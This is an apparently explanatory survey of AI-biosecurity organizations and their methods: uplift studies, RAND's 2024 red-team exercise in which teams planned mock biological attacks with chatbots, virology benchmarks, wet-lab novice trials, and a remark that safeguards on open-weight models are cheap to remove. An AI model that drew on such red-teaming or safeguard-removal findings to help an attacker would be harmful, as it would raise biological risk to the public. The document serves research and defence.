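# Organizations working on AI and biosecurity

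## What these organizations do and the terms they use

A loose group of think tanks, university centres, testing nonprofits, industry associations and government institutes works to keep artificial intelligence from making biological attacks easier. People in the field call the overlap of AI and the life sciences AIxBio. Some organizations measure how much AI could help an attacker, and some test new models before the public can use them. Others check orders for synthetic DNA, draft rules, advise ministries or hand out grants. Many do more than one of these.

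### What chatbots and biological tools might change

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge behind a vaccine can also serve a weapon. Two kinds of AI bear on this differently.

General chatbots run on large language models, and the most capable models of their time are called frontier models. Chatbots can gather scattered information, explain it to a beginner and help when a procedure fails. The fear is that they lower the skill an attacker needs, so that more people could try. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A trained scientist might use such a tool to design something not found in nature, so the fear is that someone already capable of an attack could carry out a worse one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction and credits the point about design tools to a 2023 paper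 by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink.

AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, can now operate specialised tools from plain-language requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, there is little research on how much this helps people without training.

Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American think tank RAND. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she distinguishes between AI that helps an attacker acquire a weapon, get around controls on materials, or design agents that do not exist in nature. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sets a narrower minimum on its *AIxBio* page. It asks governments to govern AI that could make it much easier to bring back extinct or laboratory-only viruses, or to create new pathogens, where either could start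 a pandemic among people, animals or plants.

Sources disagree about how close any of this is. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models can already give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". The more cautious *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk. They can both be right, since an attack requires more than good guidance. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. On design, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from end to end and a laboratory then confirmed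 it. Researchers have, however, used biological AI models to generate working viruses that infect bacteria.

Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and closely examined 57 of the best. About 23% of the 57, or roughly thirteen tools, fell into the potentially dangerous class. The often-repeated figure that 61.5% of these were fully open source needs some care, because it represents only about eight tools.

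### How the field measures danger

The central term is *uplift*, which means how much better people do a biological task with AI than with the internet alone. Suppose 20 of 100 novices solve a problem with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 solve it with a search engine and a chatbot. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A chatbot that only repeats what a search would have found has an uplift of zero, even if the transcript looks alarming. The choice between points and factors matters because a factor can be very large when hardly anyone in the comparison group succeeds.

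Definitions of uplift differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) counts any drop in the expertise, time or resources that a novice needs. Guerra's definition also includes motivation, so it would count a chatbot persuading a hesitant person to try, which a laboratory exercise with paid volunteers could not detect. The importance of uplift also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues point out that a state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but even a small gain could matter more in absolute terms because the state has the staff and equipment to use it.

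*Tacit knowledge* is practical laboratory skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down. For example, an experienced technician can often see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy, but no manual fully conveys how. For years this was the main reason to think that a well-informed amateur would still fail. People in the field now disagree about how much of a barrier it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and some researchers argue that the barrier was never as high as biosecurity experts assumed.

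Three methods produce most of the evidence. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models and sometimes people. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8% on laboratory troubleshooting questions, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Benchmarks are easy to repeat for every new model, but they don't measure whether a person could act on the answers.

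In a *red-team study*, experts play the attacker to find out what a system would let them do. In one RAND study, some teams planned a mock attack with a chatbot and others planned one without it, and reviewers compared how viable the plans were. This is closer to an attacker's situation than a quiz is, though the teams still produce only a written plan.

A *wet-lab trial* tests how well people carry out hands-on laboratory work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest so far. The nonprofit gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, which gave them no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. Researchers in such trials usually set *proxy tasks*, harmless procedures that resemble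 the dangerous ones, because performing the dangerous ones could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Drawing conclusions about weapons from a proxy result therefore requires a further argument.

The three methods also give different results, with AI doing best on written tasks and worst in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing the methods' uplift figures.

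### How the field tries to limit danger

*Pre-release testing* means assessing a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before the public can use it. For example, a developer may give a government institute access to an unreleased model for a few weeks. Developers compare the results with a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its first "High capability" safeguards. Such announcements are therefore evidence of a developer's uncertainty at least as much as of a model's ability.

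*Synthesis screening* happens later, when a design on a computer is made into a physical molecule. A company that makes DNA or RNA to order checks the order and the customer before filling it. If part of the order matches a *sequence of concern*, a genetic sequence that the screening system should flag, an employee reviews the order and may ask who the customer is and what the work is for.

*Managed access* means giving a tool only to users who have passed a check, rather than publishing it or withholding it from everyone. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, its protein-design model, to selected researchers, and Guerra cites the rules for human genome data as a precedent. Managed access fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then copy and alter the model. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from such open-weight models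 was cheap and easy.

An *information hazard* is true information whose publication could help someone do harm. For example, a precise public list of the steps where novices got stuck and a chatbot helped them continue would be useful to both safety researchers and attackers. Every organization here has to decide how to handle such findings.

### How the field formed

The older organizations were founded to address threats other than AI. RAND grew out of American military research after the Second World War. The Johns Hopkins center opened in 1998, amid worry about terrorism and the remains of the Soviet weapons programme, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) followed in 2001, the year of the anthrax letters in the United States. These organizations knew about governments, treaties and epidemics, and had little reason to study chatbots.

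Newer organizations came out of, or close to, the AI-safety movement, whose researchers and donors regard advanced AI as a possible source of catastrophe. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, belongs partly to this group. Its co-founder Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had built its programme around a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics, whether or not AI made this possible. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, recommended SecureBio partly for its care with information hazards and singled out its work on the misuse of language models.

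The two sets came together in 2023. Esvelt and his colleagues reported an MIT classroom exercise in which chatbots, within an hour, named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. The exercise had no internet-only comparison group, so it could not measure uplift, but it drew attention to the question. That July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Congress that the trend pointed to serious risk within about three years. The training company AI CERTs still cites his warning in its survey of the debate. In October a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological weapons. The Johns Hopkins center published the conclusions of a meeting on AI and biotechnology in December. Soon afterwards SecureBio wrote to the US standards institute NIST that a year of rapid AI progress had led it to expand its technical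 team.

In 2024 NTI convened more than 25 biosecurity professionals, AI experts and policymakers for the first meeting of what became its AIxBio Global Forum. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a joint article by Johns Hopkins and RAND researchers, urged governments to decide which risks deserve the most testing. Some established bodies took up AI later. The Bipartisan Commission, for example, made AI the sixteenth technology priority of its biodefence programme only after a public meeting in June 2026.

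The table lists the main organizations in roughly the order of the jobs above. "By" before a year means that the organization was already working that year, but its exact founding date is unclear.

| Organization | Type | Country | Founded | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Think tank | United States | 1948 | Studies whether AI helps plan or carry out an attack |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit tester | United States | By 2023 | Writes benchmarks of models' biological abilities |
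| Active Site | Nonprofit tester | United States | 2024 | Runs wet-lab trials |
| Gryphon Scientific (part of Deloitte since 2024) | Contract firm | United States | 2005 | Red-teams models for paying clients |
| AI Security Institute | Government institute | United Kingdom | 2023 | Tests frontier models, often before release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government institute | United States | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Tests models for national-security risks |
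| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | United States | 2023 | Brings AI developers together on thresholds |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) | Industry body | International | 2009 | Sets a shared screening protocol for DNA makers |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Standards nonprofit | Switzerland | 2024 | Develops screening standards and tools |
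| SecureDNA | Nonprofit foundation | Switzerland | By 2024 | Provides free screening software |
| NTI | Nonprofit convener | United States | 2001 | Brings governments, companies and scientists together |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | University centre | United States | 1998 | Drafts rules for biological models and data |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Policy commission | United States | 2014 | Advises US policymakers |
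| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Think tank | United Kingdom | By 2021 | Advises the UK government |
| Coefficient Giving | Funder | United States | 2017, as Open Philanthropy | Makes grants across the field |

Active Site's year comes from a jobs directory, Built In London's *Active Site* entry, and is the least secure of the exact dates.

### Four questions to ask of any of them

Organizations differ in what they can observe. A developer can study its model with the safeguards off and can see how customers use it. An outside group may have only the public version, and if that version refuses half the questions, the study's results reflect those refusals as well as the model's knowledge. Governments have intelligence on hostile programmes that almost nobody else sees. No one observes the whole path to an attack, which is why Guerra describes her own team's studies as "snapshots". In-depth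 studies also often do not fit commercial release cycles, as a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial noted in reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. By the time the results of such a trial come out, developers have usually moved on to newer models.

In *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the think tank RAND lists the donors behind this work, including a trust acting on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, and states that donors have no influence over findings. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, reports in the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) that it has supported AI-biosecurity policy work at Johns Hopkins, RAND and NTI. The member list on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page includes people from both Sentinel Bio and RAND. Because of these ties, agreement among Johns Hopkins, RAND and NTI is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected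 organizations would be, though the ties don't make their conclusions wrong.

Contracts, secrecy laws and information hazards restrict what an organization may publish. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that key evidence about malicious actors and AI safety assessments stays confidential to prevent misuse. The next report found that evaluators share results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Readers therefore cannot treat a lack of published detail as reassurance, because an organization may publish a single vague paragraph whether it found nothing or something alarming.

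The organizations differ widely in how easily outsiders can check their claims. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. This correction was possible only because the trial's records had been kept and other researchers could read them. A private briefing to a minister leaves no comparable record. Claims of prevention are even harder to check, because an attack that never happened looks the same whether a safeguard stopped it or nobody tried.

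## Studying whether AI helps plan an attack: RAND

RAND studies AI and biology through its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which it created on October 1, 2025 by merging two older centres. The Meselson Center had worked on reducing biological threats, and the Technology and Security Policy Center had studied how technologies such as AI change threats and competition between countries. CAST also works on detecting outbreaks and on mirror life, a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules. CAST and METR run Canary, which RAND describes as an initiative for evaluating the risks of frontier AI. Donors pay for much of CAST's research. RAND Europe, a sister organization, advises governments outside the United States.

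### Choosing a method

CAST's researchers use expert exercises, benchmarks and policy analysis, and they choose among them partly by how much work each takes. Expert exercises come closest to answering the main question of whether a group of attackers would do better with AI, but they are slow. RAND's 2024 red-team study gave 45 people up to 80 hours each. That is up to 3,600 hours of work before anyone graded a plan, which is too much to repeat for every new model.

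Benchmarks avoid that problem only if grading is cheap. Persaud, Lee and colleagues tested how well language models answered biology questions and wrote instructions for common laboratory techniques (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025). They automated the grading because human experts cost too much.

The tradeoff is that benchmarks are less realistic. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, who work at two private firms and not at RAND, give an example in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (2025). A model that answers only a quarter of the questions correctly looks weak, but those answers might add up to fairly complete instructions for one part of an attack. They also point out that existing question sets neglect the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as keeping it secret.

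Policy analysis addresses questions that no experiment can settle, such as which safeguard to build first. For example, *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) introduces a repeatable way to collect experts' judgements on how maturing technologies add to biological risk. The results depend on which experts take part, and Del Castello and Willis want later rounds to include a wider variety.

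### The red-team study of January 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested whether the chatbots of summer 2023 made people better at planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, each with a different attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the paper calls LLM A and LLM B without identifying them. The researchers randomly assigned each team its scenario and tools.

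The study had 12 main teams of three people. Ideally, each team had a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew chatbots. RAND supplied 27 of the 45 participants, and Gryphon Scientific supplied the other 18. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan. They could use only English-language sources and could not use printed material or the dark web.

Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, worked on one of the four scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots. The third was very experienced with chatbots but lacked a background in biology or operations.

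Eight reviewers graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four on biology and four on operations. After the first round, the reviewers who gave a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then everyone graded it again. A plan's viability score is the square root of the product of its biology and operations scores. An attack needs both halves to work, so this formula gives uneven plans a lower score than a simple average would. A plan with a 3 in each gets 3.0, while a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2, though both average 3.

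| Tools | Teams | Biology | Operations | Viability | Viability compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 4.13 | 3.06 | 3.52 | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 3.64 | +0.12 (p = 0.87) |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 3.13 | 2.81 | 2.96 | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |
| Either chatbot | 8 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.30 | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

On average, the teams with a chatbot did slightly worse, but if chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team's plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins. The result closest to a sign of uplift was a 0.88-point lead on operations for the teams using LLM A, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.14), and the same teams did worse on biology.

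A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. The two extra teams that knew little biology scored 2.12 and 1.25, both among the three lowest scores of all 15 teams. The chatbot experts came first with 5.24, but according to the logs, their score came from careful reading of published papers, not from the chatbot. The reviewers also didn't discuss this team's plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, so the team might not have come first under the same rules.

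Participants' impressions of how much an LLM had helped did not reliably predict how well their plans scored. One team said that LLM B had given it the information it needed, but its plan scored the lowest of the main 12.

### What the study could not show

Twelve teams is a very small sample. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a change of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect a difference as small as 0.22. Their published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. A real gain of half a point would fit these data, and that isn't trivial on a baseline of 3.5. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit but provides little evidence about whether there is a small one.

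Another problem is that LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the web. To some extent, the study was then comparing them with other teams who were also relying on the internet. LLM B answered more, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards, so their result doesn't cover an attacker who has one.

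The exercise also ended with a written plan, and the authors expected the laboratory work to be harder than the planning. They cited a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. The numbers don't show whether such attacks have been rare because of a lack of skill or a lack of interest.

### What the public heard

RAND had published a preliminary report in October 2023, describing its method and some early findings. In its summary, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, RAND said that AI can generate concerning text and left the operational effect to future research. The newsletter version, RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), sounded more worrying and began with the possibility that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI.

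Three months later, in January 2024, RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* reported to newsletter readers that existing models could produce troubling content but could not help with an attack. The two reports are compatible, because a chatbot can write alarming things without improving anyone's plan. Still, someone who read only the newsletters would have taken the January report as an all-clear after the warning in October.

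The study's January release overstated the result by presenting it as a finding that chatbots add nothing to the danger from non-state attackers. Walsh (2024) criticized this wording in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and discussed the study's limitations. The full report is more careful, and says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The news site DailyAI reported that plans made with a chatbot were marginally less viable, which is true of the averages but means little with a p-value of 0.64. It also quoted Mouton's warning that later models might close the gap. A fair summary is that the chatbots of 2023, with their safeguards on, gave planners no large advantage.

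### From quizzes to agents

The null result doesn't cover models released after summer 2023, and RAND's later studies have mostly tested the models themselves instead of teams of people. Some of the older tests are no longer useful, because a question that every model gets right doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They found that many benchmark tasks now provide little information about a model's ability, and that recent models had made most of their gains on difficult tasks. In theory these are the tasks that matter for real-world risk, but a benchmark score can't confirm that.

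*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) examines one way that chatbots and biological AI tools could become more dangerous together. Many biological tools are hard to use without training, and an AI agent that could choose and run one would remove some of that difficulty. To help choose which tools to study, the researchers used the Global Risk Index, the survey of 1,107 tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that Chan and colleagues cite. The index marks another 15 tools, below its most dangerous class, for case-by-case review.

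The researchers first tested whether seven language models, some closed and some with open weights, could name the right tool for a job. Of the 61 questions, 32 were about a plain function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 were scenarios describing a goal that carried some risk. The researchers asked each question both with a list of 53 options and without one, and ran each version three times. Many models scored around 80% on the plain questions, but all of the models did worse on the scenarios.

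Part of that drop came from refusals, which were common among the closed models when a question looked risky. Models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the scenarios. However, the scenarios were separate questions rather than the plain ones with context added, so they may have been harder.

The agents then had to operate two tools that the index rates as high priorities. One task was to reproduce some calculations from a published paper after the researchers removed the results, and the other was to produce a single protein design. The agents could do both tasks, but most did not succeed every time. Failures often came from mishandling data or from errors in working without supervision. Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, which suggests that even an expert would have trouble guessing what an agent needs to be told.

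Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function. They write that the scenario questions measure the "marginal uplift" an agent may provide, but no people took part, so there was no internet-only group to compare with. They measured a precondition for uplift instead. The agents' unreliability is only mildly reassuring, since AI agents get better at handling data for reasons unrelated to biology.

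### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much these results matter depends on what a person can do with good instructions. Many assessors have assumed that instructions aren't enough, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this assumption gives a false sense of security. RAND published their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in December 2025.

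Their argument begins with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also look at past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can put these things into words. If they are right, much of the knowledge that assessors call tacit can be explained to a beginner, but nobody had done so.

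Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing one virus as a test case. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. In the preprint they had posted in June 2025, they also said poor benchmarks led assessors to underestimate the risk.

The obvious objection is that nobody followed the models' instructions. People who stress tacit knowledge already expect a model to produce accurate text, but they doubt that someone without that knowledge could carry out the work it describes. The bomb-maker is also weak evidence, because he worked with chemicals rather than living material, and a case chosen because he succeeded can't show how many others tried and failed. The best evidence for the skeptics is the null result on the hardest measure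 in the Active Site trial, where novices used newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned.

But that trial doesn't settle the question either, because the models often gave the novices incorrect advice. Those who failed might have succeeded with correct advice. The two kinds of test also differ in a way unrelated to manual skill, since Brent and McKelvey could tell whether an answer was right, which novices often can't do.

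Researchers could test the two views by giving novices a harmless proxy task and splitting them into three groups. One would have only the internet, one would also have written guidance checked by experts, and one would have an experienced technician in the room. If the group with written guidance did almost as well as the coached group, Brent and McKelvey would be right that written instructions can teach most of the skill. If it did no better than the internet group and the coached group did better than both, hands-on skill would be the barrier. It would be cheaper to go through the records of existing trials and count how often people failed at a step where the AI's advice had been correct.

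For now, Brent and McKelvey have good evidence that models can supply instructions and much weaker evidence that instructions are enough. Their paper doesn't represent the views of everyone at RAND. Steph Guerra said in an interview for Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A claim that "RAND has found" something about AI and biological weapons is therefore incomplete without the researchers' names and the date.

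### Advice on what to do

CAST has also tried to identify which safeguards are worth building. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had put far more work into evaluating the risk than into practical steps against it, and picked seven strategies to develop first.

In January 2026 RAND and Helena, an organization that runs projects on global problems, held a two-day workshop in Washington for 22 people, including AI researchers, biotechnology leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how small teams each took a part of the problem, such as the abilities of models or weak points in supply chains, and proposed remedies. The teams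 also had to say what each remedy depended on and how it might fail. They produced proposals with rough plans for carrying them out, but nobody tested whether the proposals would work.

RAND gave its fullest answer in August 2026 with *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Guerra, a molecular biologist, led the study. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she had worked on biodefence policy in the White House and on partnerships at the US government's AI testing centre. "Defence in depth" means using several layers of protection so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Axios reports that the study proposes nine measures to manage access to dangerous information, keep materials away from attackers, detect signs of misuse early and deter people from trying. It counts public health preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attack is less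 tempting if the target could contain it.

Several layers of defense make sense whichever side is right about tacit knowledge, but the dispute affects which layers to fund first. If written instructions are enough, an attacker's lack of skill offers little protection, and defense depends more on controlling materials. Governments have more time to build those controls if hands-on skill is still the main barrier.

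The most contentious part of the strategy concerns open biological data and tools. Companies already keep much of their data private, so Guerra worries more about what universities and research institutes release. Closing it off could slow medical research, so she proposes managed, tiered access to the datasets that are easiest to misuse. That would work better for new data than for old, since nobody can recall copies of a dataset that has been public for years.

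## Building tests and laboratory trials: SecureBio, Active Site, universities and AI-safety nonprofits

SecureBio's AI team studies how much a chatbot can help someone who is trying to do virology, a question that Kevin Esvelt's 2023 classroom exercise at MIT raised but could not answer. The team mostly builds benchmarks that other organizations reuse. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's evaluations in the safety documents for major releases. Another SecureBio team looks for worrying pathogens in genetic sequencing data.

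Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, and Donoughe, who runs its AI work, report that the AI team tripled in size in 2025. Its funding comes from a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant, the Frontier Model Forum, US and European government contracts, and developers who license the tests. This means SecureBio earns part of its income from companies whose models it scores. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get its best-known test and check the questions, but several of its other tests are not public.

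### How SecureBio built its virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical problems. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong, often with a photograph, and the solver has to work out why or decide what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team made the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), and 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with a web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could solve, which left 322 questions, including 221 with an image. The team also left out general laboratory biology and a small amount of virology that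 it considered too hazardous.

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model when SecureBio published the test in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. SecureBio also ran older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already outperformed the median virologist. Nobody had noticed for more than a year because there was no test that would show it.

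Specialists correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the questions in their own fields, partly because the scoring is strict. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, the solver gets credit only for picking out all the correct statements. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while someone who judges each one correctly 85% of the time will do so about 44% of the time. A model with double an expert's score may therefore be only modestly better at each judgement.

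The answer key also matters, because it records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio thinks individual experts are worse than expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models have learned from the whole field's writings and are good at it. The team also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. Once models are better than the people who write the key, it is hard to tell a model's mistake from an error in the key.

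### Newer scores and harder tests

Scores have kept rising, though not very fast. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, making it the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test. Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave that model about 54%, ten points more than o3. GPT-5.6 Sol also got 68% on World Class Bio, a set of 96 open questions about things only a handful of specialists know.

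SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. SecureBio runs every model under identical settings, so the scores are easier to compare than those in companies' own announcements. The dashboard also combines the scores into a single Bio Capabilities Index.

Scores from elsewhere need more care, even when the test has the same name. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model, covers only the questions without images. It gives the length of the full test as 279 questions, not 322, and the experts' average on the text-only part as 21.1%. Beam's score isn't directly comparable with one from SecureBio's full test because the two are based on different questions.

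Such questions also leave out most of what happens when someone uses a chatbot. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio points out that the virology test covers only single exchanges. He also says that models score close to the maximum on many biology tests, as Ellison and colleagues found at RAND.

SecureBio built ABC-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents with three computer tasks related to assembling viral DNA, including writing code for a laboratory robot. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median PhD biologist on all three. The biologists did best against the models on the task with the least published guidance. They had to write code for every task, so their scores partly reflect their programming skill.

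SecureBio found some support for the robot task in a real laboratory, where a model from 2025 wrote the robot's instructions while a human assistant supplied photographs and passed back error messages. All three attempts worked. This matters to the argument about tacit knowledge because someone who has a robot needs less manual skill. The model's instructions would not help an attacker who has no robot, and SecureBio says that the benchmark covers a small part of what an attack would require.

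### The Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, helped to write the virology test. It had earlier developed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which measures conceptual knowledge that could be useful for weapons. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. The article concedes that a test of theory leaves doubts about practical use, and suggests that the virology test addresses them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, co-wrote both the article and the virology test, so he is arguing for a benchmark he helped develop.

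The center's policy lead, Jason Hausenloy, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he and others were anticipating a breakthrough moment for AI in biology, and potentially a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". High test scores alone are weak support for this forecast.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tests that developers rely on. The three most common publicly described benchmarks include SecureBio's virology test and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the nonprofit FutureHouse. The review compares what a test requires with what an attack would require. This is useful because the comparison doesn't need access to any model, and anyone can check it.

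### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Active Site's summer 2025 trial is the best evidence so far on whether high scores translate into laboratory success. It randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The novices worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial largely avoided the refusals that complicated RAND's 2024 exercise. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

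The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that can't copy itself. Active Site gives the rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
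| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row represents four people with AI and five without. Because those numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and their trial was big enough to detect that difference. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

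They therefore analyzed the data with a Bayesian model, which pools the results of all five tasks and allows for differences between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this model, there is roughly an 85% chance that AI helps at all. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the measure they registered in advance.

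If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The table shows higher figures for both groups, so a few capable people probably did well at several tasks. RAND's exercise also suggested that who took part mattered more than which tools they had.

### Who ran the trial and who paid

Active Site ran the trial under its earlier name, Panoplia Laboratories, with a senior author from METR. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation supported the trial.

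Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the Forum and Sentinel Bio were funding a large wet-lab study, but didn't say who would run it. This is almost certainly the same trial. Both have the same funders, the same laboratory safety level, the same comparison between novices with AI and novices with only the internet, and the same plan for an advisory board to review the results before publication. The one visible difference is that the Forum described access to a single leading model, while the participants ended up with models from three companies.

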